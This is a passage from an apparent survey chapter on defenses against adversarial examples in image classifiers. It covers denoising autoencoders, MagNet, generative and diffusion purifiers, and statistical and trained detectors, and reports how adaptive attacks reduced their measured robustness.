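r(x) ≈ x + σ²·∇log p(x)

where p is the probability density of the data. The gradient points in the direction in which images become more probable, so the autoencoder moves its input a short way towards the manifold.

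Suppose the data follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1 along one direction, such as the slant of a digit, and 0.02 along another that leads off the manifold. If the training noise has standard deviation σ, the ideal denoiser multiplies a displacement along a direction with standard deviation s by s²/(s² + σ²). With σ = 0.1, the factor is 0.99 for the slant and 0.04 for the other direction, so a perturbation of 0.1 off the manifold shrinks to 0.004 while the slant hardly changes. An adversarial perturbation in the second direction should shrink just as much, even though the autoencoder was trained to remove only random noise.

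This describes an ideal denoiser with unlimited data and capacity. Alain and Bengio also trained real ones on points scattered along a spiral in the plane. Near the spiral, the networks moved points towards it, as predicted. Further away, some networks moved points towards places with no data. Alain and Bengio noted that training with little noise never exposes the network to points far from the manifold, so nothing determines its behaviour there.

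### Gu and Rigazio's two cleaners

The first cleaner was an autoencoder with layers of 784, 256, 128, 256 and 784 units. Gu and Rigazio trained it to map adversarial versions of the MNIST training digits back to the originals, and clean digits to themselves. They then cleaned adversarial versions of the test digits and gave the results to their four classifiers. The error rate fell from about 100% to between 2.2% and 9.2%. The higher rates came from autoencoders trained on one network's adversarial examples and used to clean another's. Error on clean digits rose only slightly, for example from 0.9% to 1.1% for the convolutional network.

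An autoencoder trained this way might have learned only what one attack's perturbations look like. The second cleaner could not have done so, because Gu and Rigazio trained it only on digits with Gaussian noise. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, the cleaner reduced the error on adversarial digits to between 4.9% and 11.5%. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the error was between 10.0% and 16.3%.

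Then they treated the first autoencoder and the classifier as one network and searched for new adversarial examples. In the table, the size of a perturbation is its typical change per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Classifier | Error, no cleaner | Error, autoencoder trained on this network's adversarial examples | Error, denoising autoencoder (noise 0.1) | Perturbation that fools the classifier | Perturbation that fools autoencoder and classifier |
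|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 99.9% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 99.9% | 2.2% | 4.9% | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Autoencoder features, 400 units | 99.6% | 2.7% | 11.5% | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional | 100% | 2.6% | 9.1% | 0.095 | 0.038 |

The perturbations that fooled the combined networks were 41% to 60% smaller than those that had fooled the classifiers alone. (Gu and Rigazio's printed formula for perturbation size lacks a square root, but their values are close to those that Szegedy and colleagues computed with one, so the omission is probably a misprint.) Gu and Rigazio reported the same weakness in the denoising autoencoder, which they attributed to its imperfect training, but gave no figures.

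### Why the combined network was easier to fool

With a cleaner r in front of a classifier whose loss is J, the attacker wants to raise J(r(x)). By the chain rule, the gradient of this loss is

(Jacobian of r at x)ᵀ · (gradient of J at r(x))

where the Jacobian is the matrix of derivatives of the cleaner's outputs with respect to its inputs. An autoencoder is an ordinary differentiable network, so backpropagation computes both factors exactly, without the substitute gradients that rounding or JPEG requires. The attacker runs the same search as before on a deeper network. The autoencoder removes perturbations that worked on the old function, and the attacker looks for ones that work on the new function.

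This explains why an attack is still possible, but not why the perturbations got smaller. An autoencoder with a Lipschitz constant of 1 or less cannot enlarge a change to its input. The network with two layers of 100 units needed an average change of 0.084 on its own, but only 0.049 with the autoencoder in front. The autoencoder must therefore have stretched the change by a factor of about 1.7 or moved the clean digits closer to the classifier's boundary. For the convolutional network, the factor is 2.5. The training did not discourage such stretching, because the loss depends only on the autoencoder's output for clean digits and for versions of them perturbed by one attack.

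Later measurements on similar cleaners showed that cleaning moved attacked images further from the originals. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked APE-GAN, which trains its cleaner as a generative adversarial network. Their adversarial images were an average distance of 4.3 from the originals before cleaning and 5.8 after it, and cleaning made faint lines in them more pronounced. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training*, summed the absolute pixel differences on CIFAR-10 and got 7.51 before cleaning and 18.68 after it. Some of the 18.68 may be ordinary reconstruction error.

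An autoencoder in front of a classifier can sometimes make it more robust. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Role of Autoencoders in Adversarial Settings*, attacked a small convolutional autoencoder and an MNIST classifier as one network. Under PGD with a budget of 20/255, adding the autoencoder raised accuracy from 30.6% to 71.2%, but at 80/255 it raised accuracy only from zero to 2.5%. On CIFAR-10, it raised accuracy from 2.6% to 5.1% at 5/255, and it lowered the accuracy of an adversarially trained classifier. Kim and colleagues attribute the gains to features that are robust because the autoencoder learns them without class labels. Against Carlini and Wagner's smallest-perturbation attack, the gain was only about one percentage point on each dataset. These results qualify Gu and Rigazio's finding that the autoencoder makes the classifier more fragile, but they give little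 support for using it as a defense.

### Training the cleaner with the classifier in view

Gu and Rigazio thought the autoencoder had more "blind-spots" than the classifier because they had trained it without reference to the classification task. They concluded that robustness has to come from training the whole network end to end, which led them to develop their contractive network.

A denoiser can also be trained using the outputs of a fixed classifier. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, argued that ordinary denoisers leave a small residue of the perturbation, which the classifier's layers amplify until the label changes. They trained their denoiser to minimize the difference between the classifier's outputs for the clean and denoised images, instead of the difference between pixels. The denoiser won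 first place in a competition on adversarial defenses at the NIPS machine-learning conference.

*On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (Athalye and Carlini, 2018) reports an attack that ran unmodified PGD through the denoiser and classifier together. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0%, and every attempt to produce a chosen wrong label succeeded. Liao and colleagues had assumed an attacker unaware of the denoiser. Athalye and Carlini replied that any serious attacker would consider that a defense might be in place.

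Liao and colleagues' training addressed only half of Gu and Rigazio's complaint. The loss depended on the classifier, but Zhou and colleagues point out that the adversarial training examples were made against the classifier alone and never changed as the denoiser learned. When Zhou and colleagues retrained Liao's denoiser and APE-GAN on examples made against the cleaner and classifier together, robust accuracy improved, but adversarially trained classifiers were still less robust with these cleaners than without them. The same group then trained a cleaner with an added penalty on its own vulnerability and reported further gains. The cleaner itself was now undergoing adversarial training, whereas the appeal of the original design was that a defender could train it once on the data and put it in front of any classifier.

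### MagNet

Meng and Chen (2017) explicitly based their defense, MagNet, on the off-manifold claim. They reasoned that a classifier mislabels an adversarial example either because the input is far from the manifold and the classifier cannot reject it, or because the input is just off the manifold, where the classifier generalizes poorly. MagNet uses a detector for the first case and a reformer for the second, both of them autoencoders trained without adversarial examples.

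The detector rejects an input if the reconstruction error |x − r(x)| exceeds a threshold. On MNIST, Meng and Chen set the threshold so that each detector rejected at most 0.1% of clean validation digits. On CIFAR-10 they added detectors that compare the classifier's predicted probabilities for x and for r(x), much as feature squeezing does. If an input passes, an autoencoder called the reformer reconstructs it, and the classifier receives the reconstruction instead of the original input.

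Reconstruction error is a doubtful measure of distance from the manifold. Alain and Bengio had shown that r(x) − x, the difference between the reconstruction and the input, follows the slope of the log-density, which is close to zero at local minima of the density as well as at local maxima. The reconstruction error in their spiral example was small halfway between two arms, where there were no data.

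MagNet did very well against attackers who optimized against the classifier alone. Meng and Chen counted an adversarial example as handled if MagNet rejected it or the classifier labeled it correctly with MagNet in place. On MNIST, MagNet handled more than 99% of the examples from nine of ten attacks, and 92% from the tenth, which changes as few pixels as possible. On CIFAR-10, it handled between 76.3% and 100%, depending on the attack, and accuracy on clean images fell from 90.6% to 86.8%. The detector and the reformer complemented each other. When Meng and Chen raised the confidence the attack demanded, the perturbations grew, and the detector caught more of the examples while the reformer corrected fewer.

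Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker always has the classifier's weights, and distinguished attackers by what they know about MagNet. They did not claim security against an attacker who knows everything. When the attacker had both the classifier's and the reformer's weights, accuracy was about 0%. They argued that this was unavoidable, since any defended classifier is still an imperfect classifier with its own adversarial examples.

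They tried instead to defend against what they called the grey-box case, in which the attacker knows MagNet's design and training data but not its weights. They trained eight autoencoders together, with a loss term that rewarded differences between them, and picked one at random for each input, like a secret key in cryptography. An attack optimized through one autoencoder left accuracy above 90% with any of the other seven, and above 80% with a random choice. The second figure follows almost directly from the first, because the defender picks the attacked autoencoder one time in eight, and seven-eighths of 92% is about 81%. The test therefore measured how an attack on one autoencoder transfers to another, not how the defense performs when an attacker targets all eight.

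Carlini and Wagner did aim at many. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own and looked for the image x′ that minimizes

|x′ − x|² + c·(classifier loss, summed over the reformers) + d·(detector loss, summed over the detectors)

The first sum is small when the classifier assigns the attacker's chosen label after every reformer, and the second is small when no detector rejects the image. The attackers set their own detectors to reject 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%, so that an image that passed them would probably pass the defender's too. The resulting images fooled a MagNet whose autoencoders the attackers had never seen 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average perturbation grew from 1.64 to 2.25 in Euclidean length on MNIST, and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10. MagNet therefore made attacks somewhat harder, unlike Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder, but the autoencoders were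 so alike that images made to fool 32 of them also fooled another one.

In *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018) bypassed MagNet with an attack that assumed no knowledge of the defense. They optimized against the classifier alone and limited the sum of the absolute pixel changes, which tends to concentrate the perturbation in fewer pixels.

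Researchers still propose this design. *Autoencoder-based Denoising Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* (2025) applies it to systems that locate objects in images. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses a denoising generative model to project altered radio signals onto the manifold of clean ones. Most research has moved to generative purifiers, which the next section covers. *NADD* (2026) describes how they developed from denoisers like these.

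### Evidence about the pockets

The attack on the autoencoder and classifier together targets a different function from the bare classifier, so it does not refute the pocket explanation, although it is often described as doing so. Adding an autoencoder does not change the regions that the bare classifier mislabels, and the attack does not measure their size. In work on recognizing people by voice, *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026) reports that attacks optimized through the most stable of its purifiers stopped working once the purifier was removed, so those adversarial examples existed only for the combination.

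Gu and Rigazio's earlier tests, in which the attacker did not know about the autoencoder, are more informative. Gaussian noise restored the right label for just over a third of the convolutional network's adversarial digits, while an autoencoder trained to remove noise of the same strength restored about 91%. Both moved the digit, but only the autoencoder moved it towards other digit images. The direction of the move mattered, as it did in Dziugaite and colleagues' test with shuffled JPEG changes, and it should not matter if adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets. Autoencoders trained on another network's adversarial examples also worked, which is evidence against separate, scattered pockets. Gu and Rigazio took this as a sign that the perturbations have a simple structure.

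Both results are consistent with adversarial examples occupying large regions off the manifold, at least for MNIST and for perturbations made without accounting for the autoencoder. The later attacks don't contradict this, because a trained autoencoder only approximates a projection onto the manifold, and an attacker can exploit its errors. Nobody in these experiments checked whether the new adversarial examples lay on the manifold.

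## Generative models that map inputs back to the data distribution

One response to the errors of denoising autoencoders is to build a better model of the data. A generative model learns the distribution of natural images well enough to draw new samples from it, and some can also compute how probable a given image is. A purifier built on such a model replaces each input with a nearby, more probable image and passes that image to the classifier.

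### A generative classifier on MNIST

In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues tested the related idea that ordinary classifiers might fail because they are trained only to tell classes apart. If so, a model that had also learned what real data look like would be confident only on real data. They attacked a multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that can also label digits. Most generative models of the time either had no usable gradients or needed a separate, non-generative classifier on top. The MP-DBM had usable gradients and needed no separate classifier, so a successful attack would fool the generative model itself.

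The MP-DBM misclassified 0.88% of clean MNIST digits. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25, it misclassified 97.5%, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary maxout network. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that being generative is not enough, but added that some other form of generative training might still help. In their closing summary, they omitted this caveat and listed models of the input distribution as "not resistant", a broader claim than one model on one dataset can support. The result is also weak evidence about purifiers, because the MP-DBM classified each altered digit directly instead of first replacing it with a more probable one.

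### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

Song and colleagues introduced PixelDefend in 2017. It uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, reading the image row by row. Multiplying these predictions gives the probability of the whole image:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

PixelDefend visits the pixels in the same order and replaces each with the most probable value within a set distance of the original. If a pixel has the value 120 and the allowed distance is 16, the candidates run from 104 to 136. If the PixelCNN gives 112 the highest probability among these, given the pixels already chosen, PixelDefend writes 112. The result is more probable than the input, but it may not be the most probable image within the allowed distance, because PixelDefend never revises a pixel it has already chosen. Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2025) recount in *Divide and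 Conquer* that the case for PixelDefend rested on evidence that adversarial examples lie mainly in regions of low probability.

Defense-GAN, which Samangouei and colleagues published in 2018, discards the attacker's pixels altogether. A generative adversarial network includes a generator G that turns a short random vector z into an image. For each input x, Defense-GAN runs gradient descent to find the z that minimizes

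|G(z) − x|²

and the classifier receives G(z) instead of x. Because the search can get stuck, the method starts it from several random vectors and keeps the best result. Whatever the attacker does, the classifier only ever sees images that the generator can draw. The weakness is that the generator may be unable to draw the clean image either. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient-Free Adversarial Purification with Diffusion Models*, attribute the failures of early purifiers to overfitting and to the limited capacity of the generative models.

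Both defenses are hard to differentiate because PixelDefend picks the most probable value for each pixel in turn and Defense-GAN includes a full optimization run. Athalye and colleagues found that seven defenses, including these two, relied on gradient masking, and at least one of the two kept none of its claimed robustness.

### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model generates images by removing noise in many small steps. Its network learns to predict the noise in images that range from slightly noisy to almost pure noise. Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the gradient of the log-density of noisy images. A denoising autoencoder also estimates this gradient, but only close to the manifold, whereas a diffusion model estimates it at every distance.

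Nie and colleagues turned this into a defense, DiffPure, in 2022. It has three steps:

1. Shrink the input slightly and add Gaussian noise, up to a chosen level t.
2. Run the model's reverse process from level t back to zero. At each small step the network predicts the noise, the sampler subtracts part of it, and in the usual version adds a little fresh noise.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier, with no retraining.

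If x is the clean image and δ the attacker's perturbation, step 1 produces

√a · (x + δ) + √(1 − a) · noise

where a falls from 1 towards 0 as t grows. Suppose a = 0.9 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32. A perturbation of 8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 becomes 0.06 after rescaling and shrinking, about a fifth of the noise.

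For a linear unit, this much noise does not drown out the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values, so a perturbation aligned with the unit's weights changes its output about 55 times as much as random noise of the same size per pixel, and about 11 times as much as noise five times larger. Any protection therefore has to come mostly from the reverse process, which moves the noisy image towards probable images.

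More noise hides the perturbation better but also destroys more of the image's content. Nie and colleagues proved that clean and adversarial images become harder to tell apart as noise increases, but *NADD* points out that this does not guarantee that a purified image keeps its class. Suppose a toy dataset has one class at 1 and another at −1 on a line. With a = 0.9, noise carries a point from 1 across zero about once in 740 tries. With more noise, at a = 0.5, this happens about one time in six, and the reverse process then moves the point to the wrong class.

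Much of the later work tries to avoid this dilemma. Pei and colleagues add strong noise to the parts of the image that the classifier attends to and weak noise elsewhere, although they take the attention map from the attacked image. Another approach starts the reverse process from pure noise and steers it towards the input. This keeps the content but, according to *NADD*, can also rebuild the perturbation. The NADD purifier uses heavy noise and steers towards a random point in a ring around the input, neither too close nor too far.

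### How the measured robustness fell

An adaptive attack on DiffPure has to backpropagate through a large network that runs perhaps a hundred times in a row, and storing every run takes a lot of memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which saves memory by approximating the gradient. They then ran AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, and reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255.

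Lee and Kim (2023) showed that the adjoint method can overstate robustness. They recommended combining expectation over transformation (EOT) with exact gradients, computed through a reverse process with fewer, longer steps if necessary. Under that attack, accuracy fell to 46.84%. Li and colleagues later obtained 45.83%.

The latest tests concern randomness. EOT searches for one perturbation that works on average, but the classifier sees a single random draw. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, therefore fixed the random numbers so that the attack targeted exactly the purifier that would process the image. They tested their own diffusion purifier, which kept 86% accuracy on clean images. Another group, Liu and colleagues, independently did the same with DiffPure. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

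| Purifier and evaluation | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| DiffPure, Lee and Kim | PGD with EOT, exact gradients | 46.84% |
| DiffPure, Li and colleagues | Independent re-evaluation | 45.83% |
| DiffPure, Liu and colleagues | Attacker controls the random draw | 16.8% |
| Liu and Wei's purifier | PGD, one random draw per step | 71.9% |
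| Liu and Wei's purifier | PGD with EOT | 59.3% |
| Liu and Wei's purifier | PGD, attacker knows the random draw | 23.7% |

On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255, fixing the randomness lowered accuracy from 63.7% to 29.5%, compared with about 68% on clean images. The 29.5% figure is probably too high because Liu and Wei computed it with BPDA. Wang and colleagues show that diffusion purifiers make large structured changes even to clean images, so BPDA's approximation, which works for JPEG, is poor here.

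Kassis and colleagues (2025) found two errors in earlier tests of diffusion purification. Researchers had computed flawed gradients through the diffusion steps, and they had scored each adversarial image on a single run of a randomized defense. Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, summarizes the result as a collapse of diffusion purification once both errors are corrected.

Scoring each image only once can overstate robustness because the same adversarial image may fool the purifier on one run and not on the next. Suppose every image in a test set succeeds 40% of the time. Scoring each image once gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who can submit an image ten times has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once. A defender can purify each image many times and take a majority vote, which would defeat the images in this example, but Talluri reports that the robustness of the voting versions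 collapsed too. Kassis and colleagues' attack, DiffBreak, limits how different the image looks rather than the change to each pixel, so its results are not directly comparable with those in the table.

An attacker may not need access to the defender's purifier. In transfer tests by Wang and colleagues, 63.6% of the perturbations prepared through a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps succeeded against DiffPure. Ordinary PGD, aimed at the classifier alone, succeeded 6.0% of the time, and perturbations prepared through a simple mean filter succeeded 7.4% of the time, so the attacker does need a purifier of a similar kind.

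Papers on new purifiers continue to claim better results. *NADD* reports 44.23% on ImageNet under AutoAttack at 4/255, and a running time of about one second per image, compared with 47 for an earlier method. The paper denies that the gain comes from masked gradients, but it also conjectures that extra noise helps by "deceiving white-box attacks that depend upon estimates from the diffusion model", which is close to describing gradient masking. The NADD tests averaged gradients over 20 random draws and did not fix the randomness, so the figure is best compared with the 59.3% in the table, not the 23.7%.

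### What purification does to an image

Liu and Wei found that DiffPure moved attacked images further from their clean originals, although Nie and colleagues had thought it recovered the clean image. On CIFAR-10, the Euclidean distance between an attacked image and its original grew from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after it. The largest change to any pixel grew from 0.031, the attacker's limit, to 0.316. A measure of visual similarity fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Images with random noise showed the same pattern.

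Wang and colleagues reached a similar view by randomly perturbing images and observing each purifier's output. At many pixels, the output moved in the same direction regardless of the perturbation, so the purifiers redirected the changes and seldom reversed them.

A purified image is useful if it looks like natural data and keeps the right label, even if it doesn't match the original. Liu and Wei found that purification brought the attacked images as a group closer to the distribution of clean ones. But the purifiers and noise levels that brought them closest were not consistently the most robust, so closeness to that distribution cannot fully explain the robustness. Liu and Wei trace it to two other sources.

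The random numbers used in purification affect the output far more than the attacker's perturbation does. Liu and Wei took many slightly perturbed versions of one image, which lay about 1.0 from their centre on average. Purifying them all with the same random numbers shrank this average distance to 0.24, while varying the random numbers increased it to 3.28.

This makes EOT a weak attack on such purifiers. The perturbation EOT finds has a cosine similarity of only 0.17 (1 would mean the same direction) with the one an attacker would choose if they knew the random draw. Perturbations made for two different draws have a similarity of 0.08. Liu and Wei regard the robustness that disappears when they fix the draw as gradient masking, and only the rest as genuine.

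The 23.7% figure is not a fair estimate of a deployed system's accuracy, because no real attacker can foresee the next random draw. But 59.3% is only an upper bound, since an attack that averaged over many more draws might align better. Liu and Wei had no attacks with similarities between 0.2 and 1, so they could not show how quickly accuracy would fall as similarity rose. Keeping the draw secret also protects less when the attacker can try repeatedly.

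The second source of robustness is compression, which survives when the randomness is fixed. Write f for the purifier with its random numbers fixed, x for the clean image and η for a perturbation. The compression rate is

|f(x + η) − f(x)| / |η|

so a rate of 0.25 means that two inputs end up a quarter as far apart as they began. The reverse process compresses because the estimated gradient of the log-density points inwards from both sides of the manifold. The forward process does little, with a rate of about 0.9.

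Liu and Wei varied the amount of noise and the kind of reverse process. The robust accuracies all fell on one curve:

| Purifier (CIFAR-10, 8/255, randomness fixed) | Compression rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, 10 noise steps | 0.552 | 0.1% |
| Standard, 50 noise steps | 0.299 | 8.6% |
| No random numbers in the reverse process, 100 noise steps | 0.281 | 10.9% |
| Standard, 100 noise steps | 0.231 | 23.7% |
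| Reverse process only, 100 steps | 0.195 | 34.9% |

A rate of 0.231 shrinks a perturbation of 8/255 to the equivalent of about 1.8/255, and the undefended classifier withstands perturbations of that size on some images. Liu and Wei used the rate and the classifier's own sensitivity to predict robust accuracy. For the standard purifier with 100 steps, they predicted 26.0% and measured 23.7%. For the reverse process alone, they predicted 40.9% and measured 34.9%. Both predictions may be too high because they use the average rate for random perturbations, while an attacker can look for directions that the purifier compresses less.

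Liu and Wei also used the undefended classifier to measure the shape of the misclassified regions. For each of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, they took random perturbations and gradually rotated them towards the direction PGD had found, keeping their length fixed. For most images, accuracy stayed high at first and then dropped abruptly. This fits a wide cone of harmful directions around the one PGD finds, and Liu and Wei conclude that the regions are large and continuous, not small and scattered as in the pocket explanation. They also found that attacks exploit some curvature in the boundary, so the regions are not exactly those of a linear classifier.

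### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Every purifier in this section assumes that adversarial examples lie off the data manifold. Salvatore and colleagues showed how much room they have there. They sampled images that a standard CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence. These images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions, while natural images of a class vary in only 10 to 20. Almost all the images that the network confidently classifies as cats are therefore nothing like photographs of cats, and such images lie close to photographs of every other class.

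But Stutz and colleagues (2019) also found adversarial examples on the data manifold. For example, a handwritten 4 whose open top is a little narrower than usual is still a natural 4, yet a classifier may call it a 9. Because the altered digit is as probable as the original, a purifier that moves inputs toward more probable ones need not restore the original.

The same limit appears in the mathematics of diffusion purifiers. Liu and Wei show that the reverse process strongly shrinks perturbations that point off the manifold but hardly shrinks those along it. When they followed a random perturbation through the reverse process, it shrank quickly at first and then almost stopped, as what remained lay increasingly along the manifold.

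### What a perfect projector could fix

A projector that always returned the nearest natural image would remove most ordinary adversarial perturbations. If natural images vary in 20 of 3,072 dimensions near a given image, a perturbation with no preferred orientation has about 8% of its length along the manifold of natural images, and the projector would discard the rest. Liu and Wei's standard purifier leaves 23%.

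An attacker who knew about the projector would put the whole perturbation into the 20 remaining directions, where the projector removes nothing. The attack would then succeed only if the attacker could find a natural image within the perturbation budget that the classifier mislabels. The network that Salvatore and colleagues examined is right on 94.78% of clean CIFAR-10 test images, so it mislabels about one in 19. The projector cannot correct these mistakes because it leaves natural images unchanged, so correcting them requires a better classifier.

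A perfect projector can also be unstable. If an input lies halfway between two parts of the manifold, a tiny change determines which part is nearer, and the output jumps from one to the other. If the two parts belong to different classes and the attacker can reach both, the projector turns a small perturbation into a change of label.

Finally, a projector returns a natural image for any input. Given pure static, it produces the nearest natural image, which the classifier labels with its usual confidence. A system meant to refuse such inputs needs a way to recognize them.

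## Detecting adversarial inputs as anomalies

A detector rejects suspicious inputs instead of repairing them, so it does not need to find the right label for an altered image. The usual argument for detection is that adversarial examples should be improbable. Let p(x) be the probability density of the images that a classifier will receive in use. If adversarial examples have much lower density than ordinary images, a detector can catch them by flagging every x with p(x) below some threshold.

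Both early explanations of adversarial examples are compatible with detecting them as anomalies. Under the linear explanation, adversarial examples lie off the data manifold, where natural images are rare. Under the pocket explanation, they are improbable as a set, but each one need not have low density. Szegedy and colleagues compared them to the rational numbers, which together have zero probability even though the density at a rational number is the same as at the irrational numbers around it. Detection relies on each adversarial image having low density. This could be true under either explanation, so testing it cannot decide between them.

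Nobody can compute p(x) exactly for natural images, so every detector replaces it with something measurable.

### Statistics of the pixels

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*, used principal component analysis, which rewrites an image as a sum of fixed patterns. The patterns run from the one along which training images vary most to the one along which they vary least. If cᵢ is an image's coefficient for pattern i, and sᵢ is the standard deviation of that coefficient over the training images, the whitened coefficient is

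zᵢ = cᵢ / sᵢ

For a clean image, most whitened coefficients are around 1 in size. If sᵢ is 0.001, a perturbation that adds 0.01 to cᵢ adds 10 to zᵢ. The detector's score is the variance of the last whitened coefficients, starting from the 700th of 784 on MNIST and the 2,500th of 3,072 on CIFAR-10.

Hendrycks and Gimpel measured how often their detector scored a random adversarial image higher than a random clean one. A useless detector would do so 50% of the time. The rate for FGSM was 100% on all three datasets they tried. For an iterated version of FGSM, it was 100% on MNIST and about 93% on CIFAR-10. On MNIST, every FGSM image scored more than 10 billion standard deviations from the clean average. They also searched for adversarial images that scored within one standard deviation of that average. The search found none on MNIST and failed for 92% of the CIFAR-10 images.

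Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must differ statistically from the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label them correctly. But even if adversarial examples differ from the training data as a group, no single one of them need be improbable. For example, the digits that a classifier mislabels without any attack also differ as a group from the rest, though each is an ordinary digit.

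They tested for a difference between groups with the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD. For two sets of images A and B, it is

MMD = the largest value, over a family of smooth functions f, of (average of f over A − average of f over B)

If two sets of inputs come from the same distribution, no smooth function should have very different averages on them. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the largest such difference. To judge whether a measured MMD is too large to be chance, the test compares it with the values that resampled data produce when there is no real difference. For most of the datasets and attacks tested, 50 adversarial inputs were enough for the test to reject the set in all 200 repetitions. The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which makes large changes to a few pixels, required 100 on an MNIST network. Even 500 were not enough for an attack on decision trees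 that changed about one pixel per digit.

The test judges whole sets, so it cannot pick out the altered image. Grosse and colleagues therefore also trained a detector for single inputs.

### Trained detectors

Their second method adds an extra class to the classifier. They trained an ordinary network, made adversarial examples for it, and trained a new network to put those examples in the extra class. On MNIST, the new network assigned at least 99.8% of FGSM examples to the extra class at the perturbation budgets tested, and 84% of JSMA examples. The method did not always generalize to other attacks. A network trained only on FGSM examples detected 9.6% of JSMA examples and mislabeled the other 90%.

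In *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) left the classifier unchanged and attached a small detector network to one of its middle layers. They trained the detector on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On CIFAR-10, the detector was more than 80% accurate against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, even though people could not see the perturbations. They took this as evidence that such perturbations follow regular patterns, at least for the attacks they tried.

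They then gave the attacker the detector's gradients. Each step of this attack moves the image along

(1 − σ)·sign(gradient of the classifier's loss) + σ·sign(gradient of the detector's loss)

where the detector's loss is high when it takes an adversarial image for a clean one, and σ sets how much effort goes into fooling the detector. At σ = 0.3 and 0.4 the detector did little better than a coin toss, while the classifier's accuracy remained below 30%. Metzen and colleagues retrained the detector on attacks of this kind, regenerated at every step, and it then stayed above 70% for every σ. That is a real gain over chance, but only against the attack they had used in training, and with a budget of 1/255.

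### Density and distance in the network's features

A classifier's last hidden layer responds to the content of an image more than to its exact pixels, so it might offer a better place to look for anomalies. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, estimated density there. If the classifier assigns x to class t, h(x) is the output of the last hidden layer, and the average runs over the training images s of class t, the estimate is

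KDE(x) = average of exp(−|h(x) − h(s)|² / σ²)

Each training image whose features are close to those of x adds nearly 1 to the total, and each distant one adds nearly 0. A low total means that x does not resemble the usual examples of its assigned label.

They combined this with an uncertainty measure based on dropout, which randomly switches off some of the network's units. The detector runs the classifier many times with different units off and adds up the variances of the predicted probabilities. The sum is zero if the runs agree exactly, and 0.08 if one run gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives 0.5 and 0.5. In some cases the combined detector ranked an adversarial input above an ordinary one at least 90% of the time.

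Lee and colleagues, in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018), replaced the density estimate with the Mahalanobis distance. For each class c they computed the average feature vector μ, and they estimated one covariance matrix Σ for all classes. The squared distance of an input from class c is

(h(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ)

Suppose one feature has a standard deviation of 1 within a class and another, unrelated feature has 0.1. A shift of 0.5 in the first adds 0.25 to the squared distance, while the same shift in the second adds 25. Hendrycks and Gimpel applied the same whitening to pixels, but this method applies it to features and measures distance from the nearest class. At each of several layers, the method nudges the input slightly towards its nearest class and then computes the distance. A logistic regression combines the results.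 The assumption that each class forms a Gaussian cloud has some support. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), choosing the class with the smallest distance classifies images about as well as the network's own output layer, or better.

### Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, including all of those above except Lee and colleagues', which came later. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, and their own smallest-perturbation attack, set to produce a chosen wrong label. They considered three attackers:

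- One with zero knowledge, who attacks the classifier without knowing that a detector exists.
- One with perfect knowledge, who has the detector's weights as well as the classifier's.
- One with limited knowledge, who knows what kind of detector is in place and how the defender trained it, but lacks its weights and exact training data.

The attacker with perfect knowledge needs a single function that combines the classifier and the detector. Let Z be the largest of the classifier's outputs before it converts them to probabilities, and let D be the detector's output, which is positive when it judges an input adversarial. Carlini and Wagner added an eleventh class, "detected", with the output (D + 1)·Z. If Z is 8 and D is 0.5, the new class has an output of 12, so the combined classifier labels the input "detected". If the attacker lowers D to −0.5, that output falls to 4 and the combined classifier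 returns the original classifier's label. Any attack that can make the combined classifier return a chosen label from the original ten also evades the detector.

The table gives their results for five of the ten. Perturbation sizes are average Euclidean lengths.

| Detector | Attacker with zero knowledge | Attacker with perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
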